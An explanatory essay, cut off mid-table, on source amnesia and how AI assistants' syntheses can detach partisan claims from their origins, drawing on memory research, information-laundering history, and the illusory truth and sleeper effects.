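# Source amnesia and the laundering of biased claims through AI assistants

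## What it means for a claim to lose its source

Source amnesia is remembering a claim without knowing where it came from. Psychologists have used the term since 1966 and had described the phenomenon decades earlier. It can now also arise with AI assistants, the chatbots and search summaries that answer questions in their own words. An assistant often merges several pages into one text (a synthesis), and the reader may never learn who first made each claim.

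Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether rents in her city are going up. The answer includes the claim that they have risen 31 per cent since the present council took office. The number comes from the website of a party campaigning to unseat that council. A month later she repeats the claim to a friend. She isn't campaigning for anyone, and when the friend asks where she got the number, she says she read it somewhere.

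The figure comes from a partisan source, meaning a party, campaign, advocacy group, state outlet or other body with an interest in what people believe. It may still be correct, and nobody involved has lied.

A growing minority of people get news this way. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of an international survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, reports that 10 per cent of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year before. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news. About a third of the people who get news from chatbots ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so some readers rely on the chatbot for a judgement they could make themselves only if they knew where a claim came from. The survey counted standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but search engines now also put AI summaries above their results, so the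 share of people who read synthesised answers about the news is probably higher.

### Source memory and source amnesia

*The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging* (Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues, 1991) defines source memory as memory for where a fact came from, such as a person, a book or television. It traces "source amnesia" to the psychologists Evans and Thorn, who found in 1966 that hypnotised people could sometimes recall obscure facts an experimenter had read to them without remembering that the experimenter was the source. The Swiss psychologist Claparède had observed something similar in 1911. Minutes after he read a story to a patient with a severe memory disorder, she could give details of it but flatly denied that anyone had read her a story. She thought the details were an idea that had passed through her mind.

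Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) tested such observations experimentally in *Retrieval without Recollection*. Two women read made-up facts to 24 students, such as that Jane Fonda refuses to eat chicken. Half the students were tested after twenty minutes and the other half after a week. Those tested after a week credited 58 per cent of the facts they recalled to the right woman, 36 per cent to the wrong woman and 6 per cent to a guess or a source outside the laboratory, such as television. Schacter and colleagues called only this last kind of error "source amnesia", and called confusing the two women "source forgetting". Patients with serious memory disorders showed source amnesia for nearly 40 per cent of the facts they recalled, even though they were tested within seconds or minutes.

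So on the narrow definition healthy people hardly suffered from source amnesia after a week. The 58 per cent flatters them, though. With two women to choose from, half of all guesses land on the right one. If the students who had forgotten guessed evenly, 36 per cent wrong answers imply about 36 per cent lucky ones, which leaves something like 22 per cent of the recalled facts for which they really knew who had spoken. (The week-long group was only twelve students, so the figure is rough.)

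In everyday usage, which is looser than the 1984 definition, source amnesia means that a person remembers a claim but has forgotten, or never stored, where it came from. This looser sense is the useful one for discussing assistants. Each Toronto student had one source to remember per fact, the woman who read it out, but the reader of an assistant's answer has at least two, the assistant that supplied the words and the party behind them. She may remember that ChatGPT gave her the rent figure and still not know that a party produced it, which is what she needs to know to decide how far to trust the figure.

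### Three ways to lose an origin

"I read it somewhere" fits three different histories, and each calls for a different remedy.

Perhaps the assistant never showed her the party's name. It may have given the 31 per cent figure without a source, or linked to a local news site that had copied the figure without saying whose it was. In that case she didn't forget the name, and she couldn't have learned it by reading the answer more carefully. To fix this, someone would have to change the answer or the page it drew on.

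The reader may not have noticed the party's name behind a small numbered link at the end of the sentence. More links of the same kind would do little for her, but a more prominent label might help, as might a sentence that begins with the party's name.

Or she may have noticed the source, thought "well, they would put it like that", and a month later remembered the number but not which party it came from. Only this case is amnesia in the strict sense, because she knew the source and then forgot it. The label helped her judge the claim in March. To help in April, it would have to make the party's name memorable, or she would need an easy way back to the answer. This sequence also creates the conditions for the sleeper effect, in which a message that people first discounted becomes more persuasive over time.

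A researcher who met her only at the dinner could not tell these histories apart, because her reply would be the same in all of them. To distinguish them, the researcher would need to read the assistant's answer, question her right after she read it, and question her again some weeks later. A study that tests people only once, at the end, measures the total loss but cannot show where it happened.

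### How a claim gets into an answer

*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes two separate pipelines through which information reaches an AI assistant's answers. The first is training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text before its release. The second is retrieval, in which the system looks up pages while it composes an answer. Developers added retrieval partly because models made things up and knew nothing of events after their training ended. The text a model learned from can therefore be quite different from the pages it looks up, and a single answer can draw on both.

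Training adjusts a vast set of numbers inside the model, but it doesn't produce an index linking statements to the pages they came from. If the assistant learned a political party's rent figure this way, it can't cite the original page. It can search afterwards for a page that agrees with the figure, but that may not be the page the figure came from.

Material that serves someone's interests does travel by this route. Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) describes six studies that traced content from online media into training data and then into the behaviour of models, partly by training small models. Hannah Waight, one of the lead researchers, rejects the common idea that AI learns neutrally from the internet, because powerful institutions have already shaped the material. The work appeared in *Nature*, and the technology policy site Tech Policy Press gave it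 the headline *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, which applies the old metaphor of laundering to language models.

With retrieval, the assistant has the pages it draws on, so it can attach a citation, which is a link or reference for a particular statement. A citation shows where a text is, but not necessarily who is behind it. The woman could not tell from a link marked "City Rent Watch" that the party pays for the site. In-text attribution names the source in the sentence, as in "rents have risen 31 per cent, according to the opposition party". The two affect readers differently, not least because few people open links. Retrieval is also limited by what has been published. When a subject has hardly any reliable pages, which is called a data void, the interested party's own page may be most of what comes up.

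### Information laundering

The practice predates the phrase, and one well-documented example is the Soviet story that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus. *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (Bailey, 1987) traced the story while the campaign was still running. Western journalists insist on a source, so the Soviets often arranged for a friendly foreign newspaper to print a story and then quoted that newspaper. In July 1983 the pro-Moscow Indian paper *Patriot* published an anonymous letter, supposedly from a well-known American scientist. Two years later the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the allegation and cited *Patriot*. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, a later account, shows that the KGB did the same in its own writing. The "facts" it cited from the Indian press were this letter, printed in a paper known as a front for KGB disinformation.

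At first the method worked badly, because most large newsrooms knew who controlled the Soviet press and didn't run the story. Then, on 26 October 1986, London's *Sunday Express* ran it. A wire service picked it up within hours, and within weeks it was in major newspapers in more than 30 countries. The allegation was much the same as before, but it now came from a right-wing British paper with no visible tie to Moscow. The change of outlet was probably not the only reason the story spread, since a long pseudo-scientific report from East Berlin had begun to circulate around the same time.

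The vocabulary of laundering came later. In 2003 the American journalist Nicholas Confessore wrote of "idea laundering", meaning corporate lobbying that reached the public through think tanks and commentators who looked independent. In 2012 the communication scholar Adam Klein published a theory of "information laundering" that dealt with racist movements online. In *Hate Speech in the Information Age*, he calls hate speech an "illegitimate currency" that search engines, blogs and social networks can inadvertently turn into accepted knowledge.

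The German Marshall Fund's *Online Information Laundering*, from January 2018, took the comparison with money laundering furthest. Bankers divide money laundering into placement, when dirty money enters the financial system; layering, when it moves between accounts until its owner is hard to trace; and integration, when it ends up in something respectable. Similarly, a claim is first posted by an account with a hidden owner, then reposted and cited indirectly, and finally adopted by trusted news outlets or ordinary users. For example, established publications quoted "Jenna Abrams", a fictitious American with links to a Russian troll operation, who had been on Twitter since 2014, posting about both everyday and inflammatory subjects.

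Some of those who help launder a claim may do so unintentionally. *Information Laundering in Germany* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020), written for a NATO-accredited research centre, defines laundering strictly as a hostile actor's stratagem in which intermediaries distort a claim step by step and obscure its source. Passing a story on unchanged does not count. But the five pro-Kremlin stories in the study involved an average of 18 outlets and other actors each, and the scheme allows for "accidental actors" and for a first distortion that nobody intended. *Information Laundering and Globalized Media* (Arjomand) also compares the process to money laundering, and names fake news profiteers alongside intelligence services as sources of "dirty information".

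An assistant most resembles the accidental actors. For assistants, laundering means passing a claim through intermediaries so that a source with a stake in it disappears or is replaced by a more credible one, whether or not anyone intends this. The party's rent figure can be laundered even if nobody at the assistant's developer wants it to spread and the figure itself stays the same. This can happen because summaries leave out details, and the source's name is easy to omit.

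Klonick and DiResta give examples of how little design can lie behind the sources AI assistants use. In August 2026 the forum site Reddit dropped from about 3.8 per cent of ChatGPT's search citations to about 0.5 per cent within days, and nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, appears to have stopped updating its articles in April, while by one estimate AI systems had cited it some 356,000 times. These episodes show that the sources behind an answer can shift or go stale without any malign actor, and that readers have little chance of noticing, though neither episode shows a partisan claim losing its attribution.

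### Why the origin matters

The comparison with money is imperfect because a party's claim may be true, while criminal proceeds remain criminal however they are moved. Knowing where a claim came from gives a reasonable reader evidence about selection and motive. The party in the rent case could count from the year rents were lowest, and could use new lettings or all tenancies, whichever rose more. Of a dozen accurate figures, it will publish the one that hurts the council most. It also has less reason than a statistics office to check a number that suits it.

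How far a report should move someone depends on how likely the source was to make it if it is true, divided by how likely the source was to make it if it is false. Suppose the statistics office would publish the 31 per cent figure with a probability of 90 per cent if it were right and 5 per cent if it were wrong. The ratio is 18, so a reader who began at even odds should end up about 95 per cent confident. Suppose the party would publish it with a probability of 90 per cent if it were right and 45 per cent if it were wrong. The ratio is then 2, and the same reader should be only about 67 per cent confident. The party's report is still evidence for the figure, so it would also be a mistake to reject the figure outright because a party published it. A party with a grudge against the council may be the only one to find a number the council would rather hide. Once the reader has gone through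 the rent data herself, it hardly matters who pointed her to them.

Hiding a claim's source does more damage when the claim has been copied many times. Suppose five websites repeat the party's figure without naming the party, and the woman, or an assistant on her behalf, takes them for five independent reports. Multiplying the five ratios of 2 gives 32, and her confidence rises to about 97 per cent, higher than the statistics office alone would have taken it, even though all five reports come from one campaign page. Bailey encountered this reasoning in November 1986, when an African government official told her that the United States had made the AIDS virus and asked why so many newspapers would carry the story if it were untrue. He changed his mind after she explained how the story began and gave him statements from leading scientists, including Soviet ones. This is a single anecdote from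 an American official with her own side to defend, and because she gave him the origin and the science together, we can't tell which persuaded him.

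## How people remember where a claim came from, and judge it when they do not

A reader who discounted the party's rent figure in March may repeat it in April without questioning it. Psychologists usually explain such lapses with the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Source monitoring means judging where a remembered claim came from. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing, for example when they "just know" that they heard a piece of gossip from a sister and not from a colleague.

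### From reading to remembering

The framework assumes that memories are not labelled with their source. *Monitoring what is real*, a study of how people tell real events from imagined ones, lists what a memory may contain instead: details of time and place, sights and sounds, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own thinking. When the woman read the assistant's answer about rents, she took in the 31 per cent figure along with details such as the look of the screen, the kitchen she was sitting in and her irritation with her landlord. If she thought "well, they would put it like that", that thought became part of the memory too. The party's name could become part of it only if the name was on the screen and she paid attention to it.

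The woman has to store the party's name and also connect it with the figure, which psychologists call binding. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) reviews the research and concludes that people's ability to name a source depends mainly on how strongly they linked it to the claim when they first encountered it. If the link is weak, she may remember both the 31 per cent and the mention of the opposition party, but not that the figure came from the party.

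When her friend asks about the number a month later, she has to work out where it came from using what she remembers. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it was on the radio. The woman remembers text on a screen, so she says that she read it somewhere, which is true. Most such judgements are quick. If the friend pressed her, she might reason more slowly, asking herself which sites she visits or who would bother to work out a number like that.

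People can identify a source correctly without clearly remembering the occasion. *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring* discusses experiments in which people often named the correct source while reporting that they simply knew it and could not recollect the moment. Such vague knowledge may be enough to judge a partisan claim. Someone who has forgotten which party a number came from, but still senses that the source had an agenda, can treat the number with care.

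When people remember nothing useful about where a claim came from, they guess from what they know about the world. An encyclopedia entry on *Source Monitoring* gives the example of deciding whether one read about an alien invasion in a tabloid or a news magazine. Most people would say the tabloid, even if they remembered nothing about the page.

Guessing makes source memory hard to measure, because a correct guess looks the same as a memory. Suppose a researcher asks the woman whether the rent figure came from the party or from the statistics office. Let *d* be the probability that she remembers, and *g* the probability that she guesses "the party" when she doesn't. If the party was the source, she names it with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*. If the statistics office was the source, she wrongly names the party with probability (1 − *d*)*g*. Subtracting the second probability from the first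 gives *d*. With *d* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.6, she names the party 64 per cent of the time when it was the source, but most of those correct answers are guesses, since she also names it 54 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The better studies of source memory use models of this sort, with extra terms for people who don't recognise the claim.

### What weakens the link

Similar sources are easy to confuse, as when the Toronto students mixed up the two women who had read them facts. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* lists similarity between sources and poor attention during learning as known causes of error. Distraction harms memory for the source more than recognition of the claim, so someone who skims an answer while cooking may well remember a number but forget the name of its source.

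AI assistants probably make it harder to remember where a claim came from. A campaign leaflet and a statistical bulletin look very different on paper, but an assistant presents their contents in the same typeface and tone, so the reader has fewer cues for working out later which claim came from which source.

Mirny and Spiller also cite 2009 work by Kassam and colleagues, who found that people are better at remembering who made a claim if they know beforehand that the information may be important later. The woman asking about rents had no reason to think the number's origin would matter until her friend's question. *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* adds repeated experiences and the passage of time to the causes of confusion. Both apply to anyone who asks the same assistant dozens of questions every week.

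Age has a particularly large effect on source memory. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* describes source memory as more impaired in older adults than memory for the item itself, and relates the deficit to poorer performance on tests of planning and control. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) had already discussed the possibility that ageing selectively disrupts source memory. Part of the deficit seems to arise during learning and can be reduced at that stage. Older people's source memory improved when Glisky, Rubin and Davidson (2001) told them to study how each item related to its source, an instruction ordinary readers do not get.

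### Facts lose their sources more easily than opinions

The kind of claim also matters. Mirny and Spiller ran 13 preregistered experiments with 7,510 online participants to compare facts with opinions. They define a fact as a statement that someone could verify or refute, whether or not it is true.

Nearly all the experiments followed the same plan. Participants saw a series of computer-generated faces with names, each next to two facts and two opinions. They then answered some questions about themselves as a brief distraction. Finally, they saw some of the claims again and picked the person who had made each one from a panel in which half the faces were new. In the first experiment, the facts were statements such as "Aristotle was a Greek philosopher", and one of the opinions was that chocolate ice cream tastes better than zucchini. Participants matched 46.8 per cent of the opinions to the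 right person but only 34.3 per cent of the facts.

Both numbers include lucky guesses. If people chose at random among the eight faces they had seen whenever they had forgotten the source, they remembered it for only about 39 per cent of the opinions and 25 per cent of the facts, even though each source had a face and a name and the delay was only minutes.

The 12.5-point gap in that experiment is by far the largest. In the other nine experiments that found an effect, the gap was mostly between three and five points. Some of these smaller gaps were no longer statistically significant when Mirny and Spiller accounted for the possibility that they had picked unusual claims by chance. The table gives a selection, but its rows aren't strictly comparable because the number of sources and the difficulty of the test varied.

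| Material | Opinions matched to the right source | Facts matched to the right source |
|---|---|---|
| General claims (experiment 1) | 46.8% | 34.3% |
| Airbnb reviews (2a) | 43.1% | 40.4% |
| Claims about an invented disease (2d) | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| Book reviews, sources introduced as authors (5) | 36.8% | 33.5% |
| Book reviews, sources introduced as re-tellers (5) | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Long film reviews (S1) | 20.4% | 21.1% |
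| Book reviews, with only the titles as a reminder (S2) | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Headlines from invented media outlets (S3) | 26.8% | 27.7% |

Mirny and Spiller argue that people remember who stated an opinion better than who stated a fact because an opinion tells the listener something about the speaker, which strengthens the link between speaker and statement. Someone who says sunrises are prettier than sunsets reveals a taste, whereas anyone can report that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In experiment 4, the researchers added facts about the speakers, such as "I play tennis every Monday". Participants matched 42.2 per cent of these to the right person, about as many as opinions (41.1 per cent) and more than facts about the world (38.2 per cent). This supports the explanation because the added statements were facts but, like opinions, told the listener something about the speaker.

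Experiment 5 bears more closely on assistants. Half the participants read book reviews next to the people who had supposedly written them. The other half read the same reviews but learned that the people shown had drawn other people's reviews out of a hat and were only repeating them. Participants remembered the re-tellers less well than the authors, by 9.2 points for opinions and 6.9 for facts (see table). The drop for facts is almost as striking as the drop for opinions, which Daniel Mirny stresses in IESE Insight's *To be remembered, be opinionated*. Repeating someone else's words weakened memory for the source two to three times as much as stating a fact instead of an opinion did. The experiment was meant to test whether re-telling shrinks the gap between opinions and facts, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = .092).

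AI assistants retell other people's claims, as do many of the websites they draw on. The comparison has limits, because a news site that chooses to print a party's figure reveals more about itself than a person who draws a review at random. Still, if people have trouble remembering a re-teller whose face they can see, they are unlikely to do better with an original author who appears only in a link.

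Forgetting the source also prevents people from correcting their beliefs later. In experiment 6a, participants read, for instance, that a horror film takes place in a medieval castle, and later learned that the film was showing only in Italian cinemas. They then had to say which of the people they had seen was in Italy. They answered 40.6 per cent of such questions correctly when the person had given an opinion and 36.6 per cent when the person had stated a fact. Similarly, if a newspaper revealed in May that a party pays for "City Rent Watch", the news could change the woman's view of the 31 per cent figure only if she remembered that it came from "City Rent Watch".

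The IESE summary reports that people "consistently" remembered the sources of opinions better than those of facts across the 13 experiments, but three of the 13 found no difference, and two of those three most closely resemble using an AI assistant. In one, participants read 12 one-paragraph film reviews that mixed facts and opinions. A third of them did so badly at recognising the claims that the researchers excluded them, and the rest matched only about a fifth of the claims to the right source. The other experiment used headlines from invented media outlets instead of statements by people. Mirny and Spiller suggest that participants knew too little about these outlets to associate claims with them. Whatever the reason, an advantage for opinions that appears when claims are paired with faces may not extend to organisations. In both experiments people forgot the sources of facts and opinions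 alike, so these results give no reason to expect that people will remember where partisan claims came from.

The party's figure of 31 per cent is a plain fact about the world, so it reveals little about the party. A complaint that the council has "betrayed tenants" would reveal more, and a reader might remember who made it, unless the assistant had restated it as fact.

### Believing a claim because it is familiar

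People who forget where a claim came from still have to decide whether to believe it, and they are swayed partly by how familiar it is. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023), a paper on repeated opinions, describes an early demonstration by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated the validity of true and false statements, including the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, they rated more statements, some new and some repeated. They gave the repeated statements higher validity ratings than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

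Repeating a statement modestly increases how true people judge it to be. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for small studies with weak results, which seem to be missing from the literature. This means that a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen new one roughly 60 per cent of the time. The estimate for news headlines was only 0.17. Repeating the meaning in different words did not have a significantly different effect from repeating the exact words, although only 16 of the 366 estimates concerned rewording. If that holds up, an assistant that paraphrases a campaign slogan can still make it more familiar.

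The more often people see a claim, the more they tend to believe it. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Ratings of truth kept rising, but the second encounter raised them most and each later one added less.

The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. This is a reasonable habit because, as *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) points out, most of what people hear repeatedly will be true if they choose their friends and newspapers carefully. The habit misleads them when all the repetitions come from a single interested party, as when five websites copy the same campaign page.

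A statement can seem true because it is familiar, even when remembering its source would be a reason to reject it. The psychologists Begg, Anas and Farinacci tried to measure the effects of familiarity and source memory separately in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992). Their participants heard statements in male and female voices and learned that speakers of one sex told the truth while those of the other lied. Later they judged how true the statements were. Participants who remembered that a liar had made a statement could reject it, but those who had forgotten the speaker had only the statement's familiarity to go on, which was the same for lies as for truths.

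Arithmetic can separate memory for the speaker from familiarity with the statement. *R* is the probability of remembering the speaker, and *F* is the probability of accepting a statement on familiarity alone. People accept a truthful speaker's statement if they remember the speaker, or if they don't but the statement feels familiar, so the probability of acceptance is *R* + (1 − *R*)*F*. They accept a liar's statement only in the second case, so the probability is (1 − *R*)*F*. If they accept 70 per cent of the truthful statements and 40 per cent of the lies (invented numbers), *R* is the difference, 0.30, and *F* is 0.40 / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.57.

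If *R* falls to 0.05 while *F* stays the same, people will accept 54 per cent of the lies instead of 40, without any new reason to believe them. Begg and colleagues concluded that remembering the source and familiarity act separately. Remembering the source takes deliberate effort, whereas familiarity raises belief unintentionally, even in statements from speakers people know to be liars. The calculation assumes that the two processes are independent, which critics of the method have disputed. In real life familiarity also fades, so belief in a lie rises only if people forget the speaker faster than they lose the feeling of having heard the statement.

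*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020) reports experiments in which people judged new and previously seen statements from credible and less credible sources. Credible sources and repetition both raised belief, and repetition helped less credible sources about as much as credible ones. In the last experiment, statements that contradicted what people had read earlier seemed less true to them than new statements, although they had no way of knowing which version was right. The first version a reader sees therefore has an advantage over a later correction, whoever published it.

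Ye and colleagues found that when studies marked statements as false on first exposure, people on average believed repeated statements slightly less than new ones. Source cues, such as an instruction that every statement in a female voice is false, lowered the illusory truth effect by 0.73 standard deviations, more than enough to cancel it. This estimate comes from an exploratory analysis of 16 results, and the cue is much stronger than anything a reader gets in ordinary life. Knowing that a party published a figure gives her reason to be cautious, but not to conclude that the figure is false.

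The two sets of results are consistent if what matters is whether people have the source in mind when they judge a statement. In the 2020 experiments, new statements also had sources, so participants must have seen the source when judging and didn't need to remember it. In studies that give the cue only at first exposure, its benefit may depend on whether people can still recall it, as Ye and colleagues note.

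The illusory truth effect is weaker when people judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.10 for participants who did this, compared with 0.47 for those who only read or listened. The 2025 paper on advertising found no effect among people who focused on accuracy, however much advertising they had seen. But the protection seems to wear off after about two days, before most people would repeat the claim to someone else.

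### How a believable claim acquires a better source

People who have forgotten where a claim came from may attribute it to the kind of source that seems to suit it. For a plausible claim, that is a reputable source.

The clearest evidence comes from advertising. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students in Düsseldorf 80 statements about invented brands. Half were labelled "Advertisement" on a red background, and half carried the name of a supposedly independent product-testing institute on a blue one. Half the statements in each group were believable, such as the claim that a brand of glucose tablets had done well in a standardised test. The rest were not, such as the claim that only one brand of cornflakes made breakfast irresistible. The students rated each statement's credibility, spent about ten minutes memorising digits, and then took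 a surprise test.

On a scale from −3 to +3, students at first gave the believable statements an average credibility rating of 1.37 when they were labelled as coming from the institute and 0.66 when they were labelled as advertisements. After ten minutes the averages were 0.91 and 0.64. The gap shrank by well over half because the institute's statements lost credibility, not because the advertisements gained any. Forgetting a source can therefore hurt an honest organization more than it helps one with a stake in the claim, at least over ten minutes and among students who were already wary of product claims.

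Bell and colleagues used a model like the one described earlier to separate memory from guessing. When students recognised a statement, the probability that they remembered its label was at most 0.37. For unbelievable statements labelled as advertisements, it was 0.02. In a second experiment, with 111 students and some unlabelled statements, the highest probability was 0.24, and it was 0.08 for both kinds of advertisement. The students had given the statements their full attention, but about 80 statements are a lot to keep apart.

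When guessing, students tended to attribute the unbelievable statements to advertisements and the believable ones to the testing institute, although the researchers had divided both kinds equally between the two sources. Making a moderate claim therefore helped an advertiser in two ways, because students found the claim easier to believe and were less likely to suspect later that it had come from an advertisement.

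Belief can have the same effect when researchers create it. Bell and colleagues describe two experiments that Fragale and Heath published in 2004. In one, people read urban myths about contaminated food, some of them several times. The more often they had read a myth, the more likely they were to say that it came from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine known for its product tests, rather than the tabloid *National Enquirer*. In the other, people read about a murder and learned that conclusive DNA evidence pointed to one suspect. Later, they were more likely to attribute incriminating statements to a serious newspaper if the statements were about that suspect than if they were about someone else.

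Mirny and Spiller found something similar in their third experiment, in which doctors and laypeople made claims about an invented disease. When participants forgot that a layperson had made a claim, they credited it to a doctor more often if it was a fact than if it was an opinion. They showed no corresponding tendency to credit doctors' claims to laypeople. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is in the same direction as the others.

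Together with the illusory truth effect, this suggests that repeating a claim can strengthen belief in it twice. Repetition makes the claim more believable, and people are more likely to think a believable claim came from a good source. They may then treat that source as a further reason to believe it. These experiments establish the first two steps. They did not test whether the wrongly remembered source strengthens belief, though it probably does at least sometimes.

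### What to expect of partisan claims

None of these experiments followed a party's claim through an assistant to a reader, so what follows is a prediction from their results. Readers should be most likely to lose track of a claim's partisan origin when the claim is sober and factual, fits what they already think, and turns up while they are looking for something else. An example is "Rents have risen 31 per cent". A wild accusation against the council would be easier to trace, because even a reader who had forgotten where she read it would guess that an opponent was behind it. A party that wanted its material to pass for neutral information would therefore do better with selective statistics than with slogans.

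However, people do not automatically believe claims that have no source. In the second advertising experiment, students found unlabelled statements no more credible than those marked as advertisements. An unattributed claim in an assistant's answer is different because the reader sees the assistant as its source, and may trust it.

It would also help if people remembered untrustworthy sources especially well. They might, if some psychologists are right that the mind first accepts every statement as true and marks the false ones afterwards, because the marks on false statements would then be the important ones to keep. Nadarevic and Erdfelder tested this in 2013 with three fictitious speakers. Hans always told the truth, Paul always lied, and Fritz told the truth half the time. Participants remembered Hans and Paul equally well, and both better than Fritz. They seem to have remembered speakers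 whose identity helped them judge whether a statement was true. Much of what a party's press office publishes is true, so it resembles Fritz far more than Paul, and people may not remember it well as the source of a claim.

Research on cheating offers better evidence that people remember a bad source. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, studied how well people remembered whether partners had cheated or cooperated with them. Participants remembered cheaters better than cooperators when the faces looked trustworthy, but there was no difference when the faces looked untrustworthy. The pattern held in three experiments, including two in which participants also had to do a reaction-time task. Participants apparently remembered the surprise rather than the cheating itself.

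If this applies to organisations, a reader should remember the party behind "City Rent Watch" better than the party behind a page with its logo at the top, provided she learns who runs "City Rent Watch" when she reads it. People don't seem to expect memory to work this way. In *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* (2021), Mieth, Schaper and colleagues asked participants to predict how well they would remember each partner's behaviour. Participants expected to remember it better when it matched the partner's face. Someone who relies on that intuition may feel sure they will remember that a party page was partisan, and so see no need to note it.

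Informed guessing can also limit the damage. Bell and colleagues mention a reader who decides that she must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it agrees with the paper's politics. She hasn't remembered the source, but she is probably right. The woman at the dinner could reason in the same way. A figure that measures the rise in rents from the day the present council took office most likely came from someone who wants the council out. If she realised this, she might look for a second figure before repeating the first. The method works only when the claim contains a clue to its origin, such as the choice of starting date. If the assistant had reported only that rents were up 31 per cent in recent years, she would have had no such clue. The guess can also be wrong, because if the statistics office had published the same comparison, she would probably have attributed it to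 the party and discounted a number that deserved her trust.

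## The sleeper effect: when a distrusted message gains force over time

If the woman gave the 31 per cent figure little weight because it came from a party, she may believe it more a month later than on the day she read it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and they call the information that made her doubt the figure, here the party's name, a discounting cue. The effect is surprising because persuasion usually fades over time.

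Researchers have argued largely over what counts as a sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who received a message with a discounting cue come to agree with it more over time, and by a larger amount than people who never received it. In a relative sleeper effect, the distrusted message only loses less of its persuasive force than the same message from a trusted source. For example, readers who thought the rent figure came from the statistics office might lose half their confidence in it over a month, while readers who knew it came from the party stay just as doubtful. The gap between the two groups would shrink even though neither had become more convinced.

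### Discovery and doubt

During the Second World War, the US Army showed its soldiers a film series called *Why We Fight*. The psychologists Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield questioned soldiers either five days or nine weeks after a film and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. The film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. In their 1949 book, they offered several explanations. The one that became popular was that people forget the source of information sooner than the information itself, so a suspect source stops weakening the effect of a good message.

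Hovland and Weiss tested this idea in 1951. They gave people articles on four subjects, including atomic submarines and the future of cinemas, and attributed each article to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. At first the trustworthy sources were more persuasive. Later they had become less persuasive, while the untrustworthy sources had stayed about the same or become slightly more persuasive. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, put the gains for untrustworthy sources at 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the subject. None of the four gains was large enough to rule out chance.

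The participants could still say who the untrustworthy sources were, which counted against the theory that they had forgotten them. Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that the link between source and message weakens even when people remember both, an idea known as the dissociation hypothesis. The woman might remember reading something from the party, yet not think of the party when rents came up.

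Kelman and Hovland followed this up in 1953 by reminding some participants of the source just before asking for their opinions again. Agreement with the distrusted speaker fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those who got the reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who did not. The direction of both changes fits dissociation, but either change could be due to chance.

By the early 1970s the sleeper effect was in most textbooks. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, had meant to use it as a starting point for a different study, but could not produce it in seven attempts with a total of 656 participants. Participants watched a videotaped speaker argue against the widespread use of penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or in favour of massive doses of vitamin C. In the early attempts, the distrusted speaker was a "nature therapist" hostile to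 modern medicine. In the later ones, the researchers told participants that the content was not necessarily factual. Participants gave their opinions on a 15-point scale soon after the tape and again 10 to 14 days later.

Agreement with the distrusted messages hardly changed, though the sample was large enough to give the researchers a 95 per cent chance of detecting a half-point rise. One attempt did show a rise, but the vitamin C message had at first made people less favourable than others who had never heard it, and their views were only returning towards that baseline. Agreement with a credible speaker did fall significantly over the same period, at least among participants who had not heard counterarguments beforehand, so the results showed the relative effect but not the absolute one.

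Gillig and Greenwald then reread the earlier studies and found that no laboratory experiment had reported a statistically significant rise in persuasion. Researchers had been counting a narrowing gap between trusted and distrusted sources as a sleeper effect. Only the wartime study had found a real rise, and only on some of its opinion questions, with no rule for predicting which ones. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that if the sleeper effect existed, they did not know where to find it.

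### The conditions under which it returned

Gruder and colleagues answered in 1978 that most experiments had not tested the effect fairly. A discounted message can regain force only if it is persuasive by itself, if the cue cancels most of its force at first, and if people stop connecting the cue with the message while the message still has some force. Their participants read an article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points, then read a note declaring its conclusion false. Some versions also contained phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", meant to irritate readers into resisting.

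The table gives the results in standard deviations, as Kumkale and Albarracín later calculated them. The middle column compares readers who had just seen the cue with people who had read no message, so a value near zero means the cue eliminated the article's effect.

| Discounting cue | Persuasion just after the cue | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: note calling the conclusion false | −0.01 | +0.44 |
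| Experiment 1: the same method with an article on traffic lights | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Experiment 2: note that did not restate the conclusion | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Experiment 2: irritating phrases only | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Experiment 2: note that restated the conclusion | 0.15 | +0.23 |
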